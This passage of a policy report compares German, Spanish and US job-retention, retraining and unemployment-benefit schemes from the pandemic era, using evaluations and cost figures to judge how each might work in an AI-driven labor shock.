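Qualifizierungsgeld, introduced on April 1, 2024, is for workers whose tasks are disappearing but whose employer wants to keep them in a different role. The stated aims of the government's bill were to avoid unemployment caused by structural change and to secure the supply of skilled workers.

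To qualify for Qualifizierungsgeld, a firm must have at least a fifth of its staff in need of retraining because of structural change, or a tenth if it has fewer than 250 employees. The employer must normally reach an agreement with its works council or a union, and the course must last more than 120 hours and lead to a secure job in the same company. The official instructions to employment offices, *Fachliche Weisungen Qualifizierungsgeld*, set the payment at 60 or 67 percent of the net pay lost to training, whatever the worker's age or qualifications. The payment is discretionary and can last as long as the course, up to three and a half years. The employer pays for the course and the social contributions.

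A hypothetical claims handler with no children who normally takes home €2,400 a month and retrains full-time for nine months would receive €1,440 a month from the insurance fund, or €12,960 in all. The insurer employing them would pay for the teaching. Making the employer pay is a reasonable guard against deadweight, because it has little reason to fund a long course unless it has a post in mind for the worker afterwards. But this leaves out claims handlers for whom the insurer has no other post, and they are the people an AI labor shock would hit hardest.

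Firms also have a simpler alternative in the ordinary subsidy for training employees, which covers part of course fees and wages. The same reform simplified it, and the employment research institute IAB noted in its comments on the bill that the subsidy would no longer be limited to workers whose jobs were affected by structural change. An employer that can get help without negotiating a company agreement may not bother with Qualifizierungsgeld. The members of parliament asked how many firms and workers had applied for the allowance, received approval or used it since it began. Judging the allowance requires at least those figures, and it would also help to know how many trainees still work for the same employer a year or two later.

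### From emergency decrees to a permanent Spanish scheme

Spain's version grew out of the pandemic. On March 17, 2020, the government expanded the ERTE, an existing procedure for temporarily suspending contracts or cutting hours. The expansion reduced employers' social contributions and ensured that workers would not use up their ordinary unemployment benefits. It covered more than three million people in spring 2020. It was supposed to last a month, but the government extended it repeatedly until March 31, 2022.

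Gimeno Díaz de Atauri (2026), in *El Mecanismo RED tras sus primeros años de vigencia*, traces how those extensions shaped Spain's permanent program, the Mecanismo RED. By 2021 the decrees gave extra help to industries that were recovering slowly, and larger discounts to firms that trained their idle staff. The government put both ideas into the permanent program in December 2021. *Red* is Spanish for "net", as in a safety net, and is not an acronym.

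A firm cannot use the program until the cabinet activates it, in one of two modes:

| | Cyclical mode | Sectoral mode |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A general economic downturn | Permanent change in an industry that creates a need for retraining and career moves |
| Maximum duration | One year | One year, plus two extensions of six months |
| Discount on employers' social contributions | 60 percent for four months, then 30, then 20 | 40 percent throughout |
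| Retraining plan | Not required | Required |

In both modes the worker receives 70 percent of previous pay, up to a legal cap, without using up ordinary unemployment benefits. The worker may take a part-time job elsewhere but not a full-time one. The employer pays no wages for the lost hours but still owes social contributions, less the discount.

The discounts seem to decline in the wrong mode. In the cyclical mode they average about 37 percent over the year and shrink as it goes on, which pushes firms to bring people back. In the sectoral mode, where many jobs may never return, they stay at 40 percent throughout. Rising employer contributions, like those in the British tapers, would be most useful in a permanent shock.

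In both modes, employers get the discount only if they provide training. Digital skills and retraining take priority, even if unrelated to the employer's business, so a car worker can in principle train for a job in another industry. An employer that provides no training must repay the discount unless the worker refused the course. The extra public credit for training is €320 to €425 per person, depending on firm size. That might pay for a short course but not for training in a new occupation, which would depend heavily on what firms add and what other public training is available.

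Activating RED requires a joint proposal from three ministries, and the law has no procedure for settling disagreements among them. The government must inform the main unions and employers' associations but need not consult them. For the sectoral mode, these organizations can also request a meeting of their joint commission with the government to examine whether the industry's changes are permanent. Parliament does not have to vote, which makes RED quicker than the pandemic decrees.

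### Two activations in four years

The cabinet first activated RED for travel agencies, from April 1 to December 31, 2022. It began the day after the pandemic ERTE ended, when about a quarter of the industry's workers were still on the pandemic scheme. According to Gimeno Díaz de Atauri, 4,071 people were on RED in April, roughly 10 percent of the industry's workforce. The number fell almost every month and reached 933 in December, and the government did not extend the travel agency scheme.

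This apparent success is weak evidence about permanent change, because tourism had begun to recover before the scheme started. The monthly counts also do not distinguish travel workers who returned to their old hours from those who found other jobs or stopped working. The law required the government, unions and employers to assess employment in the industry a year after the first sectoral activation. That assessment was due in spring 2023, but Gimeno Díaz de Atauri found no sign that they had done it.

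The second activation, for carmakers and their suppliers, began on January 1, 2025, and was a better test because the industry was shedding jobs during the move to electric vehicles. The Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social (2024) justified the help partly by the industry's importance to Spain's commitments under the European Green Deal. A manufacturer qualified only if it had lost more than 25 percent of its workforce since April 2022 and had kept an average of more than 30 percent of its staff on ERTE. A supplier qualified only if it had earned at least 40 percent of its 2023 revenue from direct dealings with such manufacturers.

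Once the government had decided to act, the process was quick. The commission met on December 16, 2024, the cabinet approved the activation a week later, and the scheme opened on January 1. A firm then has up to fifteen days to consult its workers' representatives, and the labor authority has seven days to decide. If it misses the deadline, the firm's request goes through. The first workers could be on the scheme within about six weeks of the commission's meeting. The slow part came earlier, because the firms had to show damage over 33 months, and an AI labor shock could be over in less time.

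In Gimeno Díaz de Atauri's series, which runs to April 2026, the number of workers on the scheme never reaches 3 percent of the industry's workforce. It was around 3,500 in June and October 2025 and again in March 2026, but only 89 in May 2025 and 13 that December. He attributes the swings to firms using the scheme at different times, during their own production stoppages, often because of missing parts, a model change or a dip in orders. If he is right, a program designed for permanent change was used much of the time for the temporary interruptions that short-time work ordinarily covers.

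The rules may have encouraged this. Under the BOE's *Orden PJC/654/2026, de 29 de junio* (2026), the order that extended the scheme for the second time, a firm must submit a retraining plan for government approval and promise not to dismiss the affected workers for two years after the measures end. A carmaker that expects to need fewer people in two years would be unwise to sign, so the scheme mainly attracts firms that expect to keep their workers. Workers are free to leave, but in Spain those who resign normally get neither severance pay nor unemployment benefits, which gives them a strong reason to stay even after training for something else.

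RED is better at ending support, at least on paper. The extensions have used up the two-year maximum, so the car scheme ends on December 31, 2026. Gimeno Díaz de Atauri argues that the government could not activate it again for the same causes without evading the law. The law also created a fund to pay for RED, but the government never put money into it. The ordinary budgets of the unemployment and social security agencies have covered the bill instead, which was manageable for a few thousand people.

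### Whether either country has turned to these tools for AI

In principle, the sectoral mode fits an AI labor shock fairly well, and one Spanish legal scholar has described it as a "decompression chamber" for the effects of digital change on jobs. But Spain has activated it only twice, for travel agencies and the car industry. Because RED selects firms by industry, it could cover call centers but would miss most customer service staff elsewhere. A firm on RED may not hire new staff or outsource work at the affected site. This protects existing employees but disadvantages young applicants, and it is unclear whether buying an AI service would count as outsourcing.

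Much of Spain's 2026 debate about AI has been about dismissals instead. El Periódico's *Catalunya augmenta els ERO malgrat el rècord d’ocupació* (2026) reported that collective dismissals were rising in Catalonia despite record employment, partly because growing companies were reorganizing to prepare for AI. In October, according to Qué!'s *ERE e inteligencia artificial* (2026), Madrid's high court ruled on the first collective dismissal with AI in the background. It held that adopting a tool does not justify the cuts by itself, but that a change in the company's production model can. In November, Economía Digital's *Una empresa despide a sus trabajadores para meter Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) noted that AI was still a minority ground for dismissal but could become a common one.

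In September the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, invited unions and employers to negotiate an agreement on AI in employment and education (Quintanilla, 2026, *Sánchez lanza el ‘Plan IA360’ y convoca a los agentes sociales*). Two months later the two largest unions made 150 proposals, one of which asked companies not to use AI adoption to justify dismissals (Quintanilla, 2026, *CCOO y UGT presentan 150 propuestas para los candidatos a las elecciones*). If employers agreed, many would presumably want something in return for keeping people they no longer need, and RED would be an obvious candidate.

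In Germany, eligibility for the transfer allowance and for Qualifizierungsgeld does not depend on what caused the structural change, so firms could already use either for restructuring caused by AI. Such cases would be hard to identify in the statistics. Some politicians want to strengthen these tools. O-Ton Arbeitsmarkt's *Aus dem Bundestag* (2026) lists a motion the Greens introduced in April 2026 to make retraining easier during structural change. A government answer published by the Bundestag includes improvements to the transfer allowance among the reforms raised in earlier parliamentary proceedings.

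Germany is also debating subsidized courses that teach people to use AI. In a question reproduced in the Bundestag's *Missbrauch staatlicher Fördermittel bei KI-Weiterbildungen* (2026), the far-right party AfD cited press reports of poor teaching, subsidies for training that would have happened anyway, and possible fraud. These are allegations from an opposition party, but there is a familiar risk that when public money for training grows quickly, providers will open courses faster than officials can check them. Levy Yeyati's model treats retraining capacity as a limit on how many people can be trained, but course quality could become a constraint sooner.

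### Does short-time work delay reallocation?

Italy after 2008 is the main warning about using short-time work in a long slump, because there it mostly delayed workers' losses. It also had a drawback in Germany, which is usually treated as the success story of the same recession. In *The Employment and Output Effects of Short-Time Work in Germany*, Cooper, Meyer and Schott (2017) fitted a model to data on German firms and found that Kurzarbeit saved jobs but lowered output, because it kept workers at less productive firms and made it harder for more productive ones to fill vacancies.

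As in the British furlough calculation, this loss is small while vacancies are scarce and increases as other employers recover, so a scheme that is harmless in the first months of a shock can become harmful in the second year. In an AI labor shock, some industries could be growing while others shed staff, so the loss might be large from the start for people with skills that the growing industries want.

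Defenders of the German and Spanish variants reply that training or a move to a new employer removes the drawback. That is partly true of transfer companies, which take people off the old payroll. The Halle evidence suggests that access to one improves employment in the long run, but it shows no clear gain in earnings, so many displaced workers presumably still had to accept lower pay. Wage insurance addresses this more directly by making up part of the pay cut.

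The reply is weaker for Qualifizierungsgeld and RED, which keep people with the same employer. Training inside a firm removes the cost only if the firm has productive work for the trainee afterwards. Otherwise it postpones the job search, and people in full-time courses tend to look for work less until they finish. RED lets people train for jobs elsewhere but discourages them from leaving, because those who resign lose their severance pay and unemployment benefits. A simple fix would be to let workers keep part of those rights if they resign to take a job in another industry.

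The transfer company is the better model for workers whose jobs are gone, but it is closer to unemployment insurance than to furlough. It replaces the same share of pay as German unemployment benefit, which lasts at most a year for most people under 50. Time in a transfer company does not use up that entitlement, so a laid-off claims handler could receive up to two years of support, with help finding work during the first year. If the employer has no money to pay for a transfer company, the claims handler gets one year.

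## US payroll support: the Paycheck Protection Program and the airlines

Germany and Spain went into the pandemic with short-time work rules they could loosen, but the United States had little to build on. About half the states offered something similar through unemployment insurance, but employers rarely used it, and fewer than 1 percent of workers drew short-time benefits at any point in 2020 or 2021. Congress instead subsidized payrolls through forgivable loans to small firms, grants to airlines and a tax credit for employers that kept paying staff.

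### Loans that firms did not have to repay

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) lent mainly to firms with fewer than 500 employees. A firm could borrow up to ten weeks of payroll costs, capped at $10 million, with each worker's pay counted only up to $100,000 a year. Banks made the loans, and the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, guaranteed them.

The firm owed nothing if, in the 8 to 24 weeks after the money arrived, it spent the whole loan on payroll, rent, mortgage payments and utilities, with at least 60 percent going to payroll. Over the same period, it also had to keep its headcount at the pre-crisis level and pay its workers at least 75 percent of their previous wages.

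Congress provided $350 billion for the Paycheck Protection Program on March 27, 2020. Lending opened on April 3, and the money ran out on April 16. Congress added $320 billion a week later and $285 billion in December. By the time the program ended in mid-2021, lenders had issued about $800 billion in loans, roughly what the government spent on stimulus checks to households.

Congress relaxed the forgiveness conditions to these terms in June 2020, after firms had taken most of the loans. A firm that had cut staff could still have its loan forgiven if it restored its headcount by the end of the year or documented that lockdown rules prevented a full reopening. By late 2021 firms had applied for forgiveness on 94 percent of the 2020 loans, and the agency had approved nearly all of those applications. Congress also let firms deduct expenses paid with the loans without counting the loans as income,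 which reduced tax revenue by about $100 billion.

### What the loans saved

Almost every eligible firm took a loan, which left researchers without a natural comparison group. In *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program*, Autor, Cho and colleagues (2022) used ADP payroll records to address this problem in two ways.

The economists first compared firms with 401 to 500 employees, most of which qualified for loans, with firms of 501 to 600, most of which did not. Employment fell at a similar rate in both groups until the program began. About a month later it had fallen roughly 4 percent less at the smaller firms, but the gap was under 2 percent by July and gone by September. After adjusting for eligible firms that did not borrow, they estimated that a loan raised a firm's employment by 4 to 10 percent in mid-May and by 0 to 6 percent at the end of the year.

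A firm with 450 employees may be a poor guide to a restaurant with ten, so the researchers also compared firms with fewer than 50 workers that got a loan early with those that got one later. Five weeks after approval, employment at firms with loans was about 12 percent higher than at firms still waiting. About two-thirds of the difference came from firms that stayed open or reopened because of the loan. It is less clear whether the loans prevented permanent closures.

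The comparison by firm size implies that the 2020 loans preserved 1.98 million job-years (one job-year is one person employed for one year) at a cost of $258,000 each. Adding the larger effect at small firms gives about 3.0 million job-years at $169,000 each. Both totals are probably too high, because they assume that the effect faded gradually and reached zero only in June 2021, while the economists' earlier work found no statistically significant effect after July 2020.

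Pay and benefits for a saved job averaged about $58,200 a year, so each job-year saved cost roughly three to four and a half times that amount. The British furlough scheme cost slightly more than a year's furloughed pay for each job it saved. This comparison overstates the British scheme's advantage, because its evaluators counted jobs while the American economists counted full years of work, but the gap is still large.

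Multiplying the job-years by $58,200 implies that $115 billion to $175 billion, or 23 to 34 percent of the $510 billion lent in 2020, reached workers who would otherwise have lost their pay. The rest went to business owners and to creditors such as landlords, banks and suppliers. Firms spent the loans on wages, as the rules required, but they would have paid most of those wages anyway, so the loans freed their own cash for other uses. Autor and colleagues estimate that 72 percent of the 2020 money ended up with the richest fifth of households.

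### Why the program was fast and badly targeted

A small firm could qualify just by attesting that COVID-19 had substantially affected it. Firms that borrowed employed about 94 percent of all workers at eligible businesses, so the loans reached healthy firms about as often as desperate ones. In the first months, loans were no more common in the places the shock hit hardest than elsewhere.

Congress had few alternatives. No federal agency had a system for checking the finances of millions of small firms, and state unemployment offices were already struggling with a surge in claims. Banks could move quickly, but they tended to serve their existing customers first, so larger firms got their money sooner. Autor and colleagues describe the result as "using a fire hose rather than a fire extinguisher" and call trading precision for speed defensible.

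The 2021 loans support their view. Most of that money went to firms with fewer than 300 employees that had already borrowed once and had lost significant revenue. These loans were better targeted, with more of the money going to states with larger job losses. But when the economists compared firms just above and below the 300-employee limit, they found no effect on employment, perhaps because the recovery was already well under way.

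Other rich countries could be both quick and selective because they already had systems for tracking hours and topping up pay. Autor and colleagues want the United States to build such systems between emergencies. They recommend simplifying and expanding state work-sharing programs, the American form of short-time work, and using a separate program to help small firms with bills other than payroll.

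In an AI labor shock, a revenue test would miss the firms that automate, and a size limit would exclude the large insurers and banks that employ many of the people at risk. Paying for a firm's whole payroll is also wasteful when only some of its jobs are in danger. Under the PPP rules, a firm that pays 100 people $1,000 a week each and plans to automate 20 of their jobs could borrow $1 million, spend $800,000 on eight weeks of wages and the rest on rent, and then dismiss the 20 people with its loan forgiven. The government would have paid $1 million to delay 20 dismissals by eight weeks. Those 20 workers' wages for the eight weeks total $160,000, and a furlough scheme would have paid less than that.

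### Payroll grants for the airlines

Congress also created a program for a single industry, which makes it the closest American precedent for aid to a sector hit hard by AI. In April 2020 US airlines carried 96 percent fewer passengers than a year earlier, and the big carriers were too large for the PPP. Under the Payroll Support Program, the Treasury gave airlines and their contractors grants that they could spend only on wages, salaries and benefits. According to CBO's *The Treasury's Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026), a review by the Congressional Budget Office, the program had three rounds:

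| Law | Provided | Paid out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | $32.0 billion | $28.7 billion |
| December 2020 | $16.0 billion | $15.7 billion |
| March 2021 | $15.0 billion | $14.6 billion |

In return, companies agreed not to lay off or furlough staff against their will, or cut their pay, until a set date. They also accepted temporary limits on executive pay and a ban on dividends and share buybacks. Passenger airlines had to give the Treasury ten-year promissory notes for 30 percent of any aid above $100 million, at 1 percent interest for the first five years. Listed companies added warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, worth 10 percent of the notes. American Airlines, the largest recipient, received $12.8 billion and issued $3.7 billion in notes. The government later sold nearly all the warrants for $483 million. More than half of the notes were still outstanding in April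 2026.

The first ban on layoffs expired on September 30, 2020, with air travel still far below normal and Congress deadlocked over more aid. The next day American began furloughing 19,000 people and United 13,000, The Salt Lake Tribune (2020) reported. American's chief executive promised to reverse the cuts if a deal came within days. The second round of aid did not come until December 27, and it required airlines to recall the people they had furloughed. American's workforce was 17 percent below its January level in November, but only 7 percent below it by the end of December. The new ban on layoffs ran only until the end of March 2021, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Breaking Down the $48 Billion of Airline Industry Payroll Support*, and Congress passed the third round that month.

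In the autumn of 2020, two airlines kept workers for about as long as the subsidy required, which is a clear example but does not prove a general rule. Airlines were waiting for passengers to return, and airline employment reached its pre-pandemic level in June 2022. But in an industry whose work AI had taken over, layoffs like those of October 2020 could follow the end of every round of subsidies.

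The ban also let airlines shrink in other ways. *Commercial Aviation* (2024), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review, cites an industry estimate that 50,000 airline employees took early retirement or other voluntary exits in 2020 and 100,000 took unpaid leave. Delta had more than 91,000 employees in February 2020 and fewer than 51,000 in May. Airlines also froze nonessential hiring, and some stopped training. When passengers returned in 2021, airlines were short of crews and cancellations rose. Voluntary exits might suit an AI labor shock better, because employers would not need those workers back.

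Airlines might have managed with less federal aid. The ten largest received $50 billion, or roughly $110,000 for every full-time-equivalent job at US passenger airlines before the pandemic, including jobs that were never at risk. Between March and September 2020, several airlines raised more than $50 billion from private lenders, partly by pledging their frequent flyer programs as collateral. CBO suggests that shareholders and lenders may in some cases have been the ultimate beneficiaries. The airlines argue that federal support came first and kept them operating. American's chief executive told Congress that without the grants, airlines would have stopped flying in April 2020 and furloughed almost everyone.

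Auditors found weaknesses in how the Treasury ran the program:

- The Treasury relied on companies' own certification of how much they were owed. By September 2024 it had recovered nearly $150 million in improper payments.
- Three months after the first compliance reports were due, it had still not finished its plan for monitoring recipients, according to GAO.
- Air Wisconsin, a regional carrier, received $2.4 million too much in the first round, and the Treasury later recovered the money by reducing its next payment (Treasury OIG's *Audit of Air Carrier Worker Support Certifications* (2026)).

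Airline contractors had more serious problems. FreightWaves' *House committee slams airline contractors for layoffs after COVID aid* describes four ground-handling companies that took $595 million in aid. They promised to keep all their current staff only after a House committee had reprimanded several of them for breaking the aid's terms.

Industry was a rough guide to which companies needed aid. Congress set aside $4 billion for cargo airlines, but people stuck at home were ordering more goods, and cargo carriers used only about $828 million. Congress left them out of the later rounds. AI could likewise leave some companies in an industry needing aid and others not.

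The large airlines got their money first, partly because they already reported staff and pay data to the Department of Transportation. Some smaller businesses that applied in April 2020 had still heard nothing by early July. As with the British payroll link, aid moved fastest where the government already had the data.

### The Employee Retention Credit

The Employee Retention Credit, created by the same March 2020 law as the PPP, was more selective. An employer qualified for a quarter if a government order had fully or partly suspended its business, or if its revenue had fallen by more than half from the same quarter of 2019. The credit reduced the payroll taxes employers owed, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) refunded any excess. Employers could benefit almost immediately by holding back tax they would otherwise have paid. Charities and loss-making firms could also claim the credit.

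Most of the money from the Employee Retention Credit arrived too late to save jobs. According to GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2026), the credit had provided about $283 billion by June 2025. The IRS issued about 83 percent of the refunds, or $235 billion, from 2022 onward, after unemployment had returned to its pre-pandemic level. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Closes Out $283 Billion in Employee Retention Credit Claims* (2026) put the total at more than three times the estimate made when Congress extended the credit in 2021.

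Congress caused part of the delay by changing the rules. At first a firm with a PPP loan could not claim the credit, and most firms preferred the loan. In December 2020 Congress lifted this restriction retroactively and made the credit larger and easier to get for 2021. Stevenson observes that most businesses had not known about the tax incentives at the time, and that a new industry of advisers then sought them out to help them claim for past quarters. A payment in 2023 for keeping staff in 2020 came too late to affect the firm's decision to keep them.

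The credit also attracted fraud. Promoters persuaded employers to file doubtful claims, and until July 2025 the IRS had no authority to fine employers for erroneous payroll tax claims, so employers usually lost nothing if the IRS rejected their claims. Tax forms left out key information about eligibility, and until mid-2024 employers could file amended payroll returns only on paper, which IRS staff had to key in by hand.

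On September 14, 2023, the IRS (2023) stopped processing new claims for the Employee Retention Credit (ERC), initially through the end of the year. By then it had opened more than 250 criminal investigations involving $2.8 billion in claims, according to the legal news site JD Supra. A year later, a Treasury watchdog said the IRS should consider reviewing nearly 185,000 more claims worth almost $42 billion, according to Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA says IRS should review $42 billion in ERC claims*. Nobody knows how much the IRS paid in error in total because the Treasury declined to make the estimate the law required. In July 2025, Congress denied some of the late claims that were still pending.

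### Tax credits for firms that redeploy staff

Governments may soon consider a retention credit for AI. Anthropic proposes multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI but keep the affected workers and move them into substantially different jobs. The credits are among its baseline measures, so they would start before a large shock. Anthropic acknowledges that such incentives can prop up low-productivity firms and that the design would have to overcome noncompliance and fraud. On fraud, it cites a 2023 article about the Employee Retention Credit.

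The requirement to redeploy workers improves on the pandemic programs. A claims handler who moves into fraud investigation or customer service keeps producing, unlike one on furlough. The employer also knows which of its openings the worker could fill, which a government office would struggle to judge.

Many of the firms replacing people with AI will be profitable and will move some staff to new jobs anyway, so a redeployment credit would partly pay for moves that needed no subsidy. Suppose an insurer automates 300 claims jobs and, without help, would redeploy 100 people and dismiss the rest. A credit of $20,000 per redeployed worker persuades it to keep 40 more. The government then pays $2.8 million for 140 people, or $70,000 for each additional job. If the insurer would have redeployed only 20 people without help, the same 40 extra jobs would cost $30,000 each. The credit is therefore likely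 to be most wasteful at growing firms, which have the most openings to fill.

It also matters which tax the credit reduces. A credit that can only reduce corporate income tax is worth nothing to a firm without profits, so it would go to the employers that need it least. A refundable payroll credit would reach struggling firms, but it would also keep some weak firms in business and invite claims like those that overwhelmed the IRS. Either version would make adopting AI cheaper for some firms, because only adopters could claim it. That would benefit AI developers such as Anthropic, and might speed up the automation whose effects the credit is meant to soften.

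The IRS would also have to decide whether a new role was "substantially different" and whether AI was the reason for the move. The pandemic credit ran into trouble over simpler questions, such as whether a government order had partly suspended a business. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether employer tax credits could expand fast enough if the effects came quickly. Training costs would be easier to check, because there are invoices. The AI Workforce Training Act, a bipartisan House bill, would cover 30 percent of the cost of training staff to use, manage and build AI systems, up to $2,500 per employee a year, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan AI Workforce Training Act*, a release from Rep. Gottheimer's office. But a firm could claim that credit for training some of its staff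 and still dismiss others.

Congress could reduce the waste by paying only for redeployment above a firm's usual rate, and only after the worker had spent a year in the new job. Late payment would matter less here than in 2020, because a profitable insurer does not need the cash to get through the month. But the insurer would need to know the rules before choosing whom to keep, so Congress would have to set them in advance and refuse claims for earlier years.

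Even a well-designed credit could make things worse for people looking for a first job, because when the insurer fills a vacancy with a former claims handler, it no longer needs to hire a graduate for it.

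## Expanded US unemployment benefits, 2020 to 2021

Congress also sent money directly to people who had lost their jobs, spending slightly more on them than on the Paycheck Protection Program. Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t*, reports that the benefits went to 53 million people and cost $850 billion. Michele Evermore is a policy fellow at the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers' rights and wants Congress to rebuild unemployment insurance (UI) before AI strains it again. Others conclude from the same record that the expansion should not be repeated.

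### The system Congress had to build on

The federal government sets the basic rules for regular UI and collects a payroll tax that pays the states' administrative costs. The states pay the benefits, mostly out of their own payroll taxes, and decide who qualifies, how much they get and for how long. A typical state pays about half of a worker's previous wage, up to a maximum. The average payment in March 2020 was $378 a week.

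By 2020, the unemployment insurance (UI) system had been shrinking for decades. About half of unemployed Americans received benefits in 1950, but only about 26 percent did in the mid-2010s. The federal unemployment tax applies only to the first $7,000 of a worker's annual pay. Congress has not raised this limit in line with inflation, so the tax now covers about a quarter of all wages. In *Lessons for Economists from the Pandemic* (2024), Cecilia Rouse, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, attributes much of the system's trouble to this limit. She notes that it squeezed the budgets of state agencies and that states tightened their eligibility rules. Fewer than half the states had modernized their UI systems by 2020.

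Then weekly claims went from 207,000 in early March 2020 to more than 6 million in early April. Congress created three main programs to deal with them:

| Program | What it paid | When |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation | A flat supplement to every weekly benefit | $600 from April to July 2020, $300 from January to September 2021 |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) | Benefits for self-employed, gig and other workers outside regular UI | March 2020 to September 2021 |
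| Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation | Extra weeks for people whose regular benefits had run out | March 2020 to September 2021 |

A deadlock in Congress caused the five-month gap in the supplement. In August 2020 President Trump filled part of the gap with Lost Wages Assistance, a $300 payment funded from disaster relief. The money ran out on September 5, before half the states had started paying it.

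### Why everyone got the same $600

A supplement that brought each worker up to, say, 85 percent of their old pay would have been fairer and cheaper than a flat one. States already calculated each applicant's average weekly wage, as RAND's *Is the U.S. Stuck with a Fixed Add-On for Unemployment?* (2020) pointed out, so they had the necessary figure for anyone on regular UI. But many states lacked software that could use it to calculate the supplement.

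In March 2020, 47 Republican senators voted to cap benefits at a person's previous earnings, but states said they would need six to eight months to set that up, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2020). Congress chose $600 a week because that amount plus the average state payment roughly matched the median worker's pay.

The table shows the effect in a hypothetical state that pays half of previous wages, up to $500 a week. Each percentage is the *replacement rate*, the benefit as a share of the worker's previous pay.

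| Previous weekly pay | Regular UI | With $600 added | With $300 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 50% | 170% | 110% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 110% | 80% |
| $2,308 ($120,000 a year) | 22% | 48% | 35% |

While the $600 supplement lasted, anyone in this state who had earned less than $1,100 a week received more from benefits than from work. The real figures were similar. Rouse cites an estimate that more than 70 percent of workers received well over 100 percent of their old pay. With the $300 supplement, the median replacement rate was 100 percent.

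Republicans proposed in July 2020 to replace the $600 weekly supplement with a benefit worth about 70 percent of previous pay. The association of state workforce agencies told Congress that most states would need 8 to 20 weeks or more to implement it, according to a memo reported by AlterNet (2020). Congress then took 21 weeks to agree on a new supplement, which was also a flat amount. By the association's estimate, many states could have been paying a supplement based on previous pay by then if they had been told to start preparing.

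### Late payments and stolen ones

The law passed on March 27, and the first $600 supplements went out in mid-April, which was quick for people whose claims went through. But nearly every state's computer system crashed that month, and by the end of May states had paid only about 57 percent of claims. The British tax authority, which already had employers' payroll data, paid almost every furlough claim within days.

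States later classified some people they had paid correctly as overpaid. PUA claimants had to be out of work because of COVID-19, but several states asked about this only on the first application. In the fall, the Labor Department told those states that they needed an answer for every week, so they had to write to everyone they had paid that year. They classified anyone who did not reply as overpaid, including people who never received the letter.

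An unemployment benefit reserved for people displaced by AI would need a similar test, but claimants would find it much harder to answer. A claimant in 2020 usually knew whether the virus had closed their workplace, but a laid-off claims handler may not know whether the reason was software, a merger or a bad year.

By May 2020, international crime rings were flooding the new programs with fake claims, often in the names of real people. Some states stopped all payments while they worked out how to block the fraud. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all benefits paid. The Labor Department called the estimate too high, but GAO stood by it. The estimate fits the trend of official figures, which had risen from $60 billion in December 2022 to $76 billion two months later. Evermore's totals presumably include much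 of this money.

States had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments by spring 2023, about 1 percent of the fraud GAO estimated. Fraud and error accounted for 5.1 percent of spending on the British furlough scheme.

PUA was the program most vulnerable to fraud. A state can check a regular claim against an employer's records, but a freelance photographer has no employer. Congress did not require claimants to verify that they were unemployed, or states to verify identities, until December 2020. Rouse adds that agencies lacked the staff and technology to check claims properly or pay them quickly, which caused both the fraud and the delays.

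These losses are large, but most of the money still reached people without work. GAO's higher estimate is that criminals took 15 percent. By comparison, Autor and colleagues estimate that 66 to 77 percent of the 2020 Paycheck Protection loan money went to someone other than workers who would have lost their pay.

### What people did with the money

The delays in benefit payments were hard on the people waiting, but they gave economists a natural experiment. In *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2022) used anonymized JPMorgan Chase bank records covering about 1.5 million spells of unemployment. Among people whose paychecks stopped at the end of March 2020, they compared those whose benefits arrived in April with those whose benefits arrived in June. The two groups had spent similar amounts beforehand, but in May the group already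 receiving benefits spent an extra 42 cents per dollar of benefits.

That estimate covers the whole benefit, so the economists also compared unemployed people with similar people who still had jobs around the dates when the supplements started or stopped. Across their methods, people spent between 27 and 42 cents of each dollar within a month. Spending normally falls when someone loses a job, but it rose during the months of the $600 supplement, and the unemployed still saved money.

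However, recipients did not save ahead of the cutoff. Spending dropped as soon as the $600 ended in July 2020, although Congress had written the end date into the law. The economists' model reproduces this drop only if it assumes that households act as if surprised by changes they could have foreseen. Announcing an end date therefore does little to prepare people for it, and reducing a benefit in steps is probably kinder than ending it all at once, even with plenty of warning.

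In the same model, the supplements explain more than 20 percent of the recovery in total US spending. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Unemployment Insurance in a Crisis* (2025) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that each dollar of pandemic benefits generated $1.92 of economic activity. Multipliers like this apply when businesses are short of customers. If AI cut jobs while output held up, the extra spending would generate less activity and could raise prices more. Rouse thinks federal support and supply shortages both contributed to the inflation that followed the pandemic. The case for benefits in such an AI shock would rest mostly on how they help recipients.

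### Did the benefits keep people from working?

People might stop looking for work if benefits pay more than a job. Ganong and colleagues tested this by comparing how often people found work just before and after the supplements changed. They also compared workers whose income changed a lot with workers whose income changed less, since a flat payment is a much larger share of a low earner's income.

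The estimated effects were small with both methods. Economists measure these effects with an elasticity, the percentage by which unemployment lengthens when benefits rise by 1 percent. For the $600 supplement, it was between 0.06 and 0.11. At an elasticity of 0.1, doubling someone's benefits would lengthen a 20-week spell of unemployment to about 22 weeks. Together, the supplements account for about 5 percent of the shortfall in employment during the pandemic.

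There are good reasons not to apply that 5 percent to an AI shock. Many of the unemployed were waiting for their old employers to call them back, and the pandemic itself made people less responsive to benefits. The economists do not expect either effect to recur, but they do expect a third to. Few people were finding jobs in 2020 anyway, and the supplements were short-lived, so the money could not reduce job-finding by much. They attribute about half of the difference from earlier research to this third effect.

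In their model, the effect of benefits on the length of unemployment is 80 percent smaller than the standard pre-pandemic estimate. If half of that reduction carries over, the effect in another slump would be very roughly 60 percent of the normal size. Benefits would still lengthen unemployment modestly, and the effect would grow as hiring recovered. The elasticity for the $300 supplement, which began in 2021, was higher, between 0.10 and 0.22.

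On May 4, 2021, Montana announced that it would stop paying the pandemic benefits, and other Republican-led states followed within weeks, hoping to push people back to work. The Congressional Research Service's *How Did COVID-19 Unemployment Insurance Benefits Impact Consumer Spending and Employment?* summarizes a study of the results by Coombs and colleagues, which found that losing the whole benefit made people noticeably more likely to find work, but losing only the $300 supplement did not.

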